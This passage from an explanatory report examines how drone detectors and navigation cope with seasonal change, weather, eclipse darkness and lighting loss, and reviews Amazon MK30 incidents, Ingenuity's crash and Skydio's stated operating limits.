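The first row is the most useful field result. With the season, viewpoint and camera type unchanged, the detector scored 73.7 on drones against the sky and almost zero on drones against trees. Part of this drop may arise because trees are a difficult background for any detector. To measure that part, Dadboud and colleagues would have needed a second detector trained on real images of drones in front of trees. In simulated summer, a detector that had never trained on trees scored 64.8 against them, so a detector can sometimes find drones against trees without that training.

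The seasonal rows are much harder to interpret. The simulated winter images from the air had the lowest score, even though the detector had trained on winter images. The viewpoint had changed from the ground to the air, but that was also true for autumn and summer. Even against the sky, which should vary less between seasons than trees or ground, the score was 35.6 in winter and 81.0 in autumn. Something besides snow and leaves probably differed between the test sets, such as the size of the drones in the image, so the table doesn't establish that winter itself caused the low score.

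Dadboud and colleagues also simulated bad weather, always against the sky. From the ground, the detector trained on simulated images scored 63.0 in snow, 75.8 in rain and 98.7 in fog, compared with 67.1 in normal weather. From the air, it scored 19.8 in snow, 26.1 in rain and 35.7 in fog. The high ground-view score in fog resembles Steininger and colleagues' result for locating drones.

Drones can also be used to detect snow. *Real-Time Drone-Based Snow Detection for PV Systems* (Mazen, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for snow on solar panels that reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.75. The system then estimates how much of a panel the snow covers with a fixed brightness threshold, and these estimates can be unreliable at dawn, at dusk and under cloud. A team that tested the system only in bright sun could easily miss this problem, because the data would include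 plenty of snow but none in dim light.

### Matching images to maps in different seasons

When satellite navigation fails, some drones find their position by comparing camera images with a map. Seasonal change makes this much harder, because the map may show leafy trees and green fields while the camera records bare branches and snow.

Kinnari, Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Season-invariant GNSS-denied visual localization for UAVs*, trained a network to ignore seasonal differences. They showed it pairs of satellite images, labelled as matches if they showed the same place on different dates and as mismatches if they showed different places. In flight, the system starts with 1,000 guesses about the drone's position and heading, spread over a square 100 metres wide. About every 100 metres, it moves the guesses according to the drone's estimated motion and cuts out the piece of map that the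 camera would see if each guess were right. The network scores how well each piece matches the camera image, and the system keeps the more likely guesses.

Kinnari and colleagues tested their method between winter and summer by simulating flights over real aerial images, with 100 flights for each combination of terrain and seasonal change. It found the drone's position faster and more reliably than six other methods when the seasons differed. The only real flights were three in Sweden in October and November, which the team compared with a summer map. After 2 kilometres, the average errors were 26.5, 29.1 and 30.6 metres. The team reports errors in metres instead of a success rate, so a designer has to decide how much error is acceptable. An error of 30 metres may be small enough for crossing a town but could put a package in a neighbour's garden.

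Two details of the real flights limit what they show about seasons. The system was least reliable over forests, but the researchers think the slanted camera view distorted tall trees, which would also happen in summer. They also used the drone's true position and a terrain model to convert its images into a top-down view. A drone that had lost satellite navigation would do this less accurately.

A later system, described in *LSVL* (Kinnari, Renzulli and colleagues, 2022), can locate a drone without first knowing its approximate position. The paper reports errors of 12.6 to 18.7 metres after 23 to 44 comparisons with maps of up to 100 square kilometres, including cases where one image showed winter and the other summer. These results suggest that training can overcome much of the seasonal change in appearance when the layout of roads, buildings and fields stays visible. Finding a person on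 snow is a different task because the person has no fixed place on a map.

### How real weather compares with simulated weather

Cameras on a mast can film in weather that would ground a drone. For *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues recorded grassy dunes from a height of 30 metres between March and December 2023. They used readings from a nearby weather station to find footage with wind above 35 kilometres per hour or rain of about 5 millimetres per hour, and added footage with moderate to heavy haze. Annotators labelled the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and animals, most of which appear tiny in the images.

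The team compared an ordinary single-frame detector with a version that uses three frames taken a second apart. Both were trained on normal-weather footage. The mAP figures below come from a lenient version of the score that doesn't require tightly fitting boxes.

| Weather | Labelled objects | Average size (pixels) | One frame | Three frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2,506 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
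| Wind | 366 | 15 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Rain | 235 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Haze | 867 | 19 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The one-frame detector scored higher in rain and haze than in clear weather, but the weather may not be the reason. The objects in the rain and haze footage were larger, and 39% of those in the clear footage came from other places. Van Lier and colleagues could not deduce a relationship between the weather and this detector's performance. The advantage of using three frames is more convincing because it appears in all four sets. Movement helps to separate a small person from a similar-looking bush, even when the wind is moving the bush.

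Haze lowered the scores for the smallest objects, those under 10 pixels across. The three-frame detector's score on them fell from 0.81 in clear weather to 0.66 in haze, and the one-frame detector's fell from 0.65 to 0.42. The smallest objects are usually the farthest away, with the most haze in front of them. An average over all sizes can hide this loss.

These falls can't be compared directly with falls in simulated haze, because van Lier and colleagues used simulated haze only for training. Their result is still a good test of simulation, since they added the haze to half the training images and then tested the detectors on real haze. The one-frame detector's overall score rose from 0.59 to 0.64. The three-frame detector's overall score barely changed. Its score on the smallest objects rose from 0.66 to 0.77, recovering most of the difference from clear weather, but it lost some accuracy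 on larger objects.

In AegisBench, by contrast, training on simulated darkness did not help with real night images. Van Lier and colleagues may have had more success because they fitted their simulated haze to the scene. They calculated distances from the camera's known height and angle, and made the haze patchy and low-lying. Haze also preserves part of the signal, while the darkest images may contain almost none.

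In *DrIFT*, switching from simulated to real images lowered the detector's score far more than adding simulated snow did. Against the sky, the detector trained on simulated images lost 4 points in simulated snow and 58 points on real footage from the same season and viewpoint. A score in simulated snow is therefore a poor estimate of the score in real snow, even if the simulation ranks two detectors correctly.

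### Mixed conditions and small samples

Outdoor conditions tend to change together. Van Lier and colleagues filmed haze in November and December, when the sun is low and the vegetation has changed. In Cyprus, the sun's height, the shadows and the temperature of the panels all changed with the time of day. With a weather log, researchers can compare footage that differs in fewer ways, but only if the condition they are studying sometimes occurs without the others.

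The worst weather is the least likely to appear in field measurements. Dadboud and colleagues simulated rain, snow and fog because they could not fly in those conditions, and Pouladi and colleagues used synthetic fog partly because real foggy drone footage is hard to collect and label. If pilots fly in light snow but not in heavy snow, the average score for "snow" describes only light snow. A camera on a mast avoids this problem, but its footage leaves out the drone's motion and the dust or snow that the rotors stir up.

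Most of the samples come from very few places. Vourkos and colleagues had 38,000 images for training and testing their detectors, but they compared flight settings on 60 panels in one park. Van Lier and colleagues filmed all their bad-weather footage at one group of dunes, and Kinnari and colleagues made their real flights over two areas. Extra frames from the same place do little to fix this. If a detector worked at three randomly chosen sites, the 95% upper bound on the share of sites where it fails would be 63%, by the same calculation as for three dusty flights.

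### What adding real images gained

Kinnari and colleagues tested the value of winter images by training a second copy of their network without any. In the simulated flights, this copy took longer to find the drone's position and made larger errors. They also retrained a rival network on their multi-season images and found that it improved. Two different designs benefited, which makes it more likely that the data was responsible. But on the October flight, when the trees still had their autumn leaves, the network trained without winter images found the drone's position faster.

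Real images made a larger difference in *DrIFT*. On real winter footage, the detector trained on simulated images scored 3.2 overall, while the one trained on labelled real images scored 34.4. Dadboud and colleagues also tried adapting the first detector with unlabelled real images, which takes much less work, but their best overall score was 8.9. Labels were worth the effort here, although the comparison favours the detector trained on real images because its training and test footage came from the same camera.

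Even though it was trained on real images, that detector scored only 0.5 against trees, because those images showed drones against the sky. For the delivery drone, a thousand labelled photographs of empty snowy gardens could reduce false alarms but would contain no examples of people. The team needs images of people on snow, in dark and pale clothing, from many gardens and on different days. It should also keep some gardens only for testing.

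## Solar eclipses and other sudden losses of light

A total solar eclipse takes a sunny yard to twilight and back within minutes. Few teams are likely to have images of this or even to list it as an operating condition, and leaving it off the list does not lower a coverage score. But eclipse light is easy to study, because astronomers know years in advance where to set up their instruments.

### How daylight changes during an eclipse

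The Moon covers the sun slowly at first. *Measurements of spectral irradiance during the solar eclipse of 21 August 2017* (Bernhard and Petkov, 2019) reports that in Oregon the partial phase lasted 73 minutes before totality, when the Moon hid the whole sun for 85 seconds. During the partial phase, the light falls roughly in proportion to the visible area of the sun. Möllmann and Vollmer based their 2006 model of eclipse light on this rule, according to *Light level measurements during total solar eclipse*, an amateur astronomer's account. The model slightly overestimates the light near the end of the partial phase because the sun's edge is dimmer than its centre.

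Light falls most steeply just before totality. Fienberg, in *How Dark Does It Get During a Total Solar Eclipse?*, puts full midday sun at about 100,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface). With 99% of the sun covered, about 1,000 lux remains, similar to an overcast day and 6.6 halvings below full sun. Barely a minute later, totality begins and the level is about 5 lux, a further 7.6 halvings.

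Totality is far from completely dark. Fienberg compares it to civil twilight, the period just after sunset, and notes that a night with a full moon is at least ten times darker. Bernhard and Petkov found that visible light fell by a factor of 11,460, which left 35 times as much light as a full moon gives. Fienberg explains that the sky looks black in many photographs of totality because capturing the corona, the sun's bright outer atmosphere, requires short exposures.

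Most of the remaining light enters the atmosphere outside the Moon's shadow, scatters at high altitude, travels sideways into the shadow and scatters again towards the ground. Emde and Mayer (2007) traced this path by computer for the eclipse of March 2006 in *Simulation of solar radiation during a total eclipse*. The corona adds less than 0.1% at nearly all the wavelengths they modelled.

The light during totality comes from outside the Moon's shadow, so a wider shadow makes totality darker. Clouds darken it too. In Turkey in 2006, under a shadow 173 kilometres wide, a light meter's reading fell from 116,000 lux to about 3 (Hänel, 2006, *Expeditionen zu den Sonnenfinsternissen der Jahre 2005 und 2006*). Kurita (2017), in *Change of sky brightness during Total Solar Eclipse*, used a camera to estimate 12.7 lux under a 140-kilometre shadow in Oregon, and 1.0 lux under cloud and a 250-kilometre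 shadow in Shanghai in 2009. Shadow width and cloud both differed between Kurita's two eclipses, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in brightness came from each.

The colour and direction of the light also change. For *Measuring Zenith Sky Brightness and Color Changes* (2026), Birriel, Schwegman and Hargesheimer pointed light meters straight up at two American sites in April 2024. During totality, the overhead sky became bluer and was slightly brighter than in nautical twilight, the stage after civil twilight. Hänel's group saw a yellow-orange glow near the horizon, and Emde and Mayer's simulation reproduces these sunset colours in every direction. The glow is uneven at first. In the amateur's phone readings from Wyoming in 2017, the light at the start of totality measured about 5 lux on the side where the shadow arrived and more than 270 lux on the opposite side.

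Shadows sharpen shortly before totality. Hänel noticed the same effect in Spain in 2005, about five minutes before the ring phase of an annular eclipse. The full sun is half a degree wide, which blurs the edge of the shadow cast by a person's head by two or three centimetres. A thin crescent of sun blurs some edges much less. From 55 metres up, a camera with an 85° field of view and 4,000 pixels across records about 2.5 centimetres per pixel, so the delivery drone's camera would barely record the difference until the drone descended.

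Eclipses also produce patterns on the ground. Gaps between leaves project crescent images of the sun. Experts in La Nación's *Los expertos coinciden sobre el eclipse* (2026) expected these "moons on the ground" to be the first visible sign of the eclipse. Faint moving stripes called shadow bands can appear close to totality. *An Eclipse-Ballooning Study of Shadow Bands During the April 2024 Total Eclipse* (2026) mentions a video of them on snow-covered ground in New Brunswick, so eclipse light and snow can occur together.

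### Whether automatic exposure can keep up

A standard light-meter formula gives the exposure time a camera needs:

exposure time in seconds = 250 × N² ÷ (lux × ISO)

N is the lens's f-number, which is lower for lenses that admit more light, and ISO is the camera's sensitivity setting. As an illustration, a small drone camera might have a fixed f/2.8 lens and an ISO range of 100 to 6,400.

| Conditions | Light (lux) | Halvings from full sun | Exposure at ISO 100 | Exposure at ISO 6,400 |
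|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sun | 100,000 | 0 | 0.2 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Sun 91% covered | 9,000 | 3.5 | 2.2 ms | 0.03 ms |
| Sun 99% covered | 1,000 | 6.6 | 20 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Totality, Oregon 2017 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 s | 24 ms |
| Totality, Fienberg's typical value | 5 | 14.3 | 3.9 s | 61 ms |
| Totality, Turkey 2006 | 3 | 15.0 | 6.5 s | 102 ms |
| Totality under cloud, Shanghai 2009 | 1 | 16.6 | 20 s | 306 ms |

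This camera can expose correctly during the partial phase, even with 99% of the sun covered, but totality is close to its limit. If the software caps exposure at 50 milliseconds, as Kim and colleagues did on their ground robot, the camera can expose correctly down to about 6 lux. That is low enough for the light level during totality in Oregon, but not quite low enough for Fienberg's typical value. With a stricter cap of 10 milliseconds to reduce motion blur, the limit rises to about 31 lux, and an image taken at 5 lux has a sixth of its normal brightness.

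The speed of the change is much less of a problem. Bernhard and Petkov measured a roughly tenfold fall in visible light during the last half-minute before totality. If the fall is steady, that is about 7% per second, or 0.26% per frame at 30 frames per second. Average image brightness would fall from 128 to 127.7 before the exposure rule corrected it, and a camera that took two seconds to react would produce images only 14% too dark. The fall may be faster at some moments, but even a tenfold fall in five seconds is only 1.5% per frame. The phone readings from Wyoming fell at a similar speed, from nearly 1,700 lux to about 750 in ten seconds. Phones are poor light meters, but a constant error in their scale would not affect the ratio between those readings.

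Even a correctly exposed image contains more noise in dim light. At 5 lux with a 50-millisecond exposure, each pixel collects about one-eightieth as much light as it does in full sun with a 0.2-millisecond exposure. Random variation in the number of photons is therefore about nine times as large relative to the signal, not counting noise from the electronics. This variation alone could reduce the recall of a detector trained only on clean daytime images.

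The AegisBench detectors failed completely at 4.5% of the original light, about as much as remains when an eclipse covers 95% of the sun. But AegisBench darkened images after they were taken, whereas a real camera would compensate for dim light with a longer exposure. The comparison becomes relevant when the camera can't adjust any further. In the Shanghai light, with exposure capped at 10 milliseconds, the image would have about 3% of its normal brightness.

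### Drives and flights during eclipses

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, tested its fleet in Blacksburg, Virginia, during the 2017 eclipse. The company said its car "successfully drove" on highways and city streets as the eclipse reached 91%. It compared the changing light to entering or leaving a tunnel, and credited radar and lidar with making its perception robust.

The drive is weak evidence about totality. If full sun gives 100,000 lux, about 9,000 lux remains at 91% coverage, nine times Fienberg's figure for an overcast day. The announcement includes no detection rates, and a car with radar and lidar could drive safely even if its cameras missed something.

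Researchers have flown instruments through eclipses to study the atmosphere and the light. In April 2024, the shadow-band team launched two balloons with light sensors from Texas and flew another sensor on an aircraft about 3.6 kilometres above Vermont. For the eclipse of 12 August 2026, NASA planned to use a high-altitude aircraft and balloons, according to Europa Press' *La NASA estudiará el eclipse total que cruzará mañana España* (2026). Such flights can supply light levels for a simulator, but they do not test whether a detector finds people.

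A drone filmed the 2026 eclipse from central Spain. Cameron (2026), in *Drone time lapse reveals the total solar eclipse from start to finish*, describes a dark landscape beneath a halo of orange light, with totality lasting just over a minute. The video shows that a drone can fly and record through totality, but it does not show what a detector would have found in the images. The ground may look darker in the video than it did to people there if the camera set its exposure for the bright sky.

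Chávarri (2026), in *España enmudece en la noche fugaz de un eclipse solar inédito*, reported that the eclipse passed in Spain without a serious incident. This is little evidence of how well drone vision systems worked, because a detector could have missed many people without anyone being injured, and operators may have kept their drones on the ground.

None of these records is a controlled test of a drone's detector in eclipse light. Such a test would need to film the same scene from a drone before, during and after totality, with the people in the footage labelled and a light meter beside them.

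### Whether images taken at dusk are enough

There is a strong case for relying on dusk images when the camera looks straight down. During an eclipse, a detector that processes one frame at a time receives a dim, noisy, bluish image with hardly any shadows, much like one taken after sunset. It receives no information about the sun's height or how quickly the light changed. In Turkey, the street lights even came on during an eclipse. A team can collect dusk images every evening, while an eclipse gives them only a few minutes at one place and may not return there for generations.

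The 2026 eclipse was even more like dusk in Spain, because the sun was already setting. In April 2024, the sun stood 49° and 57° above the horizon at Birriel and colleagues' two sites. The sun's height matters less to the detector than to other software on the drone. A program that estimates light from the time of day will predict bright daylight throughout totality, and may leave a lamp off or select a detector trained for daytime.

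Total eclipses are also harder for forward-facing cameras than dusk. After sunset, the sky is brightest on one side, so a drone can turn away from the glow. During totality, the whole horizon glows, and a camera that sets exposure by average brightness may leave the ground too dark in every direction.

In low light, some cameras switch to a monochrome night mode that uses near-infrared as well as visible light. This would help less during an eclipse than at other times, because near-infrared light fell about four times as far as visible light in Bernhard and Petkov's measurements. A camera that waits several seconds before switching could also spend much of a short totality in the wrong mode, and be in the wrong mode again when the sun returns.

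Eclipses also draw people outdoors to watch from gardens, fields and car parks. Dunn (2024) reported about 22,000 more vehicles in New Hampshire for the April 2024 eclipse than at the same time a year earlier. If a person is normally beneath the drone in 5% of drops but in 50% during an eclipse, the risk per drop rises tenfold even if the detector's recall stays the same.

Like snow cover, an eclipse affects a whole local fleet at once. The Moon's shadow travels faster than sound, so it crosses a city 30 kilometres wide in less than a minute and a half. If an operator there has 200 drones and each makes a drop every 20 minutes, about 20 drops would happen during a two-minute totality. Even if every one of them failed, the annual error rate would barely change, because two minutes is only 0.0004% of a year.

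Total solar eclipses are rare at any one place, but a company that operates in many regions is likely to encounter them more often. The 2026 eclipse was mainland Spain's first total one in more than a century, but a longer one follows in summer 2027, according to ABC News in *August's total solar eclipse will sweep over Spain, Iceland and Greenland* (2026). The dates are known in advance, so an operator can also schedule a pause in flights.

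Good dusk images should cover most of what a downward-facing detector needs, but many teams may not have them, because the night footage in public drone datasets is often well lit and lacks light readings. A team could film people in unlit yards after sunset while a meter reads between about 1 and 15 lux, the range measured during totality, and label each image with the reading. This would also improve the drone's performance on ordinary evenings, which matter far more over a year.

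The remaining differences are better tested on the whole aircraft. In a large hall, engineers could set the drone's clock to noon, dim the lights tenfold over 30 seconds, hold them at 5 lux for two minutes and raise them again. This would reveal faults in exposure control and mode switching without waiting for an eclipse. To reproduce the bright horizon, they would need to add lights around the walls.

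### Losses of light that approach zero

A lighting failure at night can leave a scene darker than an eclipse would, and do so faster. If a lamp gives a yard 10 lux and then goes out under a full moon, the light falls to less than 0.5 lux, halving more than four times, possibly between two frames. Without the moon, starlight provides roughly 0.001 lux. In that light, the example camera would need an exposure of about five minutes at its highest sensitivity, which is useless on a moving drone.

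Flying from sunlight into an unlit building is just as abrupt. Suppose the light drops from 100,000 lux outdoors to 50 lux just inside the door. The outdoor exposure is now 2,000 times too short, and the average brightness of the image falls from 128 to about 0.06, which rounds to zero in an ordinary 8-bit image. The simple exposure rule divides by that average, so it no longer gives a usable exposure. A designer must add a separate rule for black frames, such as raising the exposure to its maximum.

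Coming back out causes the opposite problem. The image saturates at 255, so the rule can only halve the exposure each frame, and it needs 11 halvings. At 30 frames per second, the camera is blind or badly overexposed for about a third of a second, in which a drone moving at 3 metres per second covers about a metre. An eclipse doesn't test this behaviour because its light falls smoothly.

Deeper inside the building, there may be little or no daylight, as in Turkar and colleagues' culvert. This is sensor loss, so training on images taken at dusk would not help a detector there. The drone needs a lamp, lidar or a thermal camera.

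The lamp works only at short range, because its light spreads out with distance. A lamp that gives 100 lux at 2 metres gives about 6 lux at 8 metres, roughly the minimum the example camera needs with a 50-millisecond exposure. At 55 metres it gives 0.13 lux. The lamp could therefore help the delivery drone check a dark yard during the last part of its descent, but not from its arrival height. The operator can't anticipate a failed yard light as they can an eclipse, so the drone has to detect the darkness itself and stop the drop.

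## Accidents, service suspensions and manufacturers' stated limits

Accident records can include failures that no simulation or field test covered, because accidents involve the whole aircraft in uncontrolled weather. The records are also easy to misread, because a drone that crashes in dust may have had a faulty altitude sensor or a software bug, and training its detector on dusty images would not have prevented the crash. Designers can learn about training data from an accident only if the record shows which part failed and whether that part was trained on data.

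Amazon's MK30 delivery drone entered commercial service in November 2024 and has a fairly long public record. The table combines files from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aircraft accidents, with press accounts, mainly FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

| Date | Place | Event | Circumstances in public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
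| September 2024 | Pendleton, Oregon (test range) | Two drones collide | Test of flight after an engine failure |
| 16 December 2024 | Pendleton | Two drones cut their motors in the air | Software update; rain disputed |
| January to March 2025 | All delivery sites | Amazon pauses deliveries | Dust disturbing an altitude sensor |
| 21 February 2025 | Pendleton | One drone has a collision | Test with deliberate obstacles |
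| 1 October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit a crane | Crane raised after the morning check |
| 18 November 2025 | Waco, Texas | One drone clips an internet cable | Climbing after a delivery |
| 20 November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | One drone hits a fibre-optic cable and lands on a garage | Climbing after a delivery |

Some of these events provide little evidence about missing conditions. In the February 2025 test, staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Only two rows of the table mention weather, and in both the suspect sensor was an altitude sensor.

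### The motor cut-offs in Oregon

On the morning of 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Faulty lidar readings had led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers, according to NTSB documents cited in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

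The NTSB case number is WPR25LA063. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

Accounts differ on whether it was raining. In January 2025 Stuff, relaying an earlier Bloomberg report, wrote that Amazon had traced the crash to a software problem related to light rain. Claims Journal reported in May that both drones flew through light rain, and that the NTSB had found the update made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The RecallCheck copy gives the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), meaning that visibility and cloud allowed pilots to fly by sight. Light rain is common in such conditions, so this doesn't settle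 the matter.

Drizzle may have fallen on the range without appearing in the weather data the NTSB used, but that is a guess. Rain is a plausible trigger because raindrops reflect laser pulses much as dust does, and a passing shower would explain two failures within four minutes. A bug that appears only when the drone starts its landing sequence would explain them just as well. The evidence that the update played a role is much stronger than the evidence that rain did.

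Under either account, more training images of rain would not have prevented the crashes, because the function that failed measured height and none of these accounts describes it as learned. If rain was the trigger, the remedy was to test the new software by flying it in rain before relying on it, since any rainy flights before the update would have shown little about how the lidar behaved afterward.

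A team can account for software updates by treating the version as one more factor in its coverage table. In the earlier example of eight factors with four values each, a new version starts with 32 untested pairs, such as the new version with rain or with dust. Few teams could repeat every test after every update, but the list of untested pairs would at least show them which old results they are relying on.

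Amazon had also left the squat switches off the MK30. These were two metal prongs under its predecessor, the MK27, that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not have been enough to confirm a landing.

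Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the older arrangement would have prevented the accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the switches and that the MK30 is safer than earlier models. Her objection has some merit, since nobody has published a test of the old switches on the new aircraft. But Kudrna also told Bloomberg that Amazon had used several sensor inputs to ensure that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident. If that protection was added in the later updates, a single bad reading was enough to cause the December accident.

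### The dust that Amazon had planned for

Amazon suspended all commercial drone deliveries on 17 January 2025. It told GeekWire (2025) that it was changing the drone's software and that the December crashes were "not the primary reason" for the suspension. It later attributed the suspension to dust. Amazon writes that it knew Phoenix would be dustier than its other sites and had designed the drone to be safe there, but that flight data from Arizona later showed that dust could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong altitude. The company reports no safety event in service from this cause.

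According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the FAA said that on 12 March it approved a test plan that "validates numerous software updates, including updates to the altitude sensing systems". Amazon's deliveries resumed around the end of March.

Amazon therefore foresaw dust but underestimated its effect on one particular sensor. Amazon has not published the MK30's operational design domain (ODD), but it presumably included dust, so a check for missing entries would probably not have caught the error. To prevent such errors, an ODD entry for dust needs to give a range of densities and test results for each sensor across that range.

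More training images would not have helped here either, unless the altitude software used machine learning, and Amazon doesn't say whether it did. Recordings from the altitude sensor in Arizona dust probably would have helped, if engineers had collected them before the launch and used them to set the software's filters. Amazon has not said how dense the dust was, how often the readings were wrong or whether dust also affected the cameras, so it is impossible to tell from the suspension whether the detector finds people in dust.

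Amazon deserves credit for finding the problem from flight data before it caused an accident in service, though this was about two months after deliveries began.

Amazon cites 5,166 flights and 908 hours in the air as evidence that the drone is safe. If all of those flights had been ordinary deliveries in typical weather and none had failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.06% per flight. In November 2026 Amazon put its traffic at nearly 6,000 flights a day, and at that volume a rate of 0.06% would mean three or four failures daily. The flights were not a random sample, because testers deliberately disabled motors and flight computers and put toys on the landing spot.

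The December crashes and the dust issue may be the same problem, since both involve false altitude readings and the approved updates covered altitude sensing. This is an inference, because Amazon hasn't said that the sensor affected by dust was the lidar.

### Collisions with a crane and with cables

Two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. Adam Report's blog post *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's narratives. Amazon's ground crews scan the surrounding rooftops each morning and again around midday. That day they scanned at about 06:58 and found no obstructions. The crane's crew raised it between 07:30 and 08:00. One drone struck the boom at 09:49. Another left the delivery centre at 09:56 and struck the boom at 09:58.

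The NTSB narratives give no cause. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of the agency's files, lists the 09:58 collision as a "factual report" with no probable cause, and records calm wind and ten miles of visibility. The heights are also uncertain. The planned route was at about 200 feet. The crane operator put the top of the boom at 197 feet but estimated that the drones struck it at 150 to 165 feet. The earlier drone's data ends at a height of about 200 feet, some 150 feet before the crane.

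Amazon had foreseen temporary obstacles, presumably the reason it sends out ground crews, and according to FLYING, its obstacle tests included construction cranes among the props. But its scans were scheduled about five hours apart, and a crew can put up a crane in half an hour. The narratives don't report whether the drones' cameras recorded the boom or whether any software marked it, so nobody outside the investigation can judge whether more training images of cranes would have helped. Holding departures along a route as soon as a drone disappears on it would have been a simpler way to prevent the 09:58 collision.

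The cable strikes are even less well explained. In Waco, the drone damaged its propellers on an internet cable and made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. In Huntington Woods, near Detroit, the drone struck a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage or shed, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information* (Carmody, 2026) reports that nobody on the ground was hurt.

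The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash. Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026) quotes a report that the NTSB had not decided whether to open its own investigation, while Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) says both agencies are investigating. Neither agency has announced a cause.

A detector may miss a thin cable because its training images contain too few thin cables, or because the camera barely resolves the cable. In an image 4,000 pixels wide from a camera with an 85° field of view, a cable one centimetre thick is about one pixel wide at 20 metres. Investigators cannot tell which of the two caused a miss without the images from the flight.

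### Ingenuity over featureless sand

The best-explained accident of this kind involved NASA's small Mars helicopter Ingenuity, which navigated partly by tracking visible features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. On its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop on 18 January 2024, it climbed to 12 metres. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that about 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter was back on the ground by 32 seconds after take-off.

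In the most likely scenario, the navigation errors left the aircraft moving sideways at touchdown, it hit the slope of a sand ripple hard, and the sudden tilt overloaded the fast-spinning rotor blades, snapping all four. The investigators had no eyewitnesses or flight recorder, and they acknowledge that other scenarios fit the data. However, photographs and flight data point to a high sideways speed at landing, so the main step in the explanation looks sound.

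Ingenuity's engineers had designed the tracking for flat, pebbly ground and for no more than five flights over 30 days. By its 72nd flight, the helicopter had reached steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. In delivery-drone terms, the mission had moved outside a clear operational design domain (ODD). That was a reasonable risk for an experimental aircraft that had already flown for almost three years with nobody underneath, but a delivery company could not defend it in the same way.

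The feature tracker was conventional geometric software, not a trained network, so there was no training set to extend. The failure was more like losing a sensor, because there was very little detail in the sand for the camera to record. A sharper camera might have picked up more, and a navigation method that didn't depend on ground texture would have avoided the problem. Snow can cause the same problem on Earth, but drones there can usually use satellite navigation as well.

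### What Skydio tells its users

Manufacturers' instructions show which conditions a company already knows are difficult for its drones. Skydio's long list for its R10 drone includes dust, smoke and debris in the air. These can degrade the drone's camera-based estimate of its own motion, which may affect obstacle avoidance and its ability to hold its position. Dust can also settle on the navigation cameras and stop them working properly until someone cleans them.

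Skydio warns that its drone may have difficulty detecting and avoiding glass, mirrors, glossy walls and plain surfaces. Bright, even light on a plain wall can wash out the contrast the drone needs to navigate. Direct sun through a window, a strong lamp or a reflection can saturate part of the image. Some artificial lights flicker too fast for people to notice but leave bands across the camera image. Skydio also warns about very thin objects and repeating patterns such as chain-link fences.

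More training data would fix few of these limits, because the camera captures too little usable detail from saturated patches and blank walls. Thin objects and fences are the most likely exceptions, if the camera can resolve them.

Skydio gives exact limits for wind (22 miles per hour) and temperature (−20 to 50 °C), but none for dust, brightness or surface texture. Operators therefore have to judge by eye whether the air is too dusty. The phrase "may reduce visibility" also doesn't indicate how often this happens. Snow is not on the list, although the temperature range extends well below freezing, so readers have to infer that the warning about uniform surfaces applies to fresh snow.

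If the R10 loses reliable navigation, it may switch to what Skydio calls Attitude Mode, in which it no longer holds its position and a pilot must fly it. If the pilot does nothing, the drone may start an emergency landing after a short delay. This is sensible for a drone with a pilot at the controls, but the MK30 flies autonomously. According to FLYING, when the MK30 meets unexpected weather, it switches to vertical flight and uses its perception system to look for a clear place to land. In thick dust or snow, it would therefore depend on that system when the system was least reliable. Amazon tests this response with simulated failures that include fog and blocked landing zones, but has not published detection rates from those tests.

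### Why accident records undercount vision failures

No accident described here has been confirmed to result from training a detector without images of certain weather. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because most of them would never produce an accident report.

Accident counts can understate detector errors. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 drops over snow, and in 1% of them a person is standing in the drop area. If the detector misses 5% of those 1,000 people, it allows 50 unsafe drops. If one in ten of those packages hits the person, there are five accidents, and the other 45 errors go unnoticed unless someone reviews the images. Grounding drones in bad weather also keeps that weather out of the accident statistics.

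Some recorded events are never fully investigated. FLYING reports that the NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and declined to investigate. Amazon itself had reported the strike, and the FAA did open an inquiry. The NTSB's decision was reasonable because the strike caused no injuries and little damage. But designers lose information that could help prevent serious strikes, since a minor one can have the same cause.

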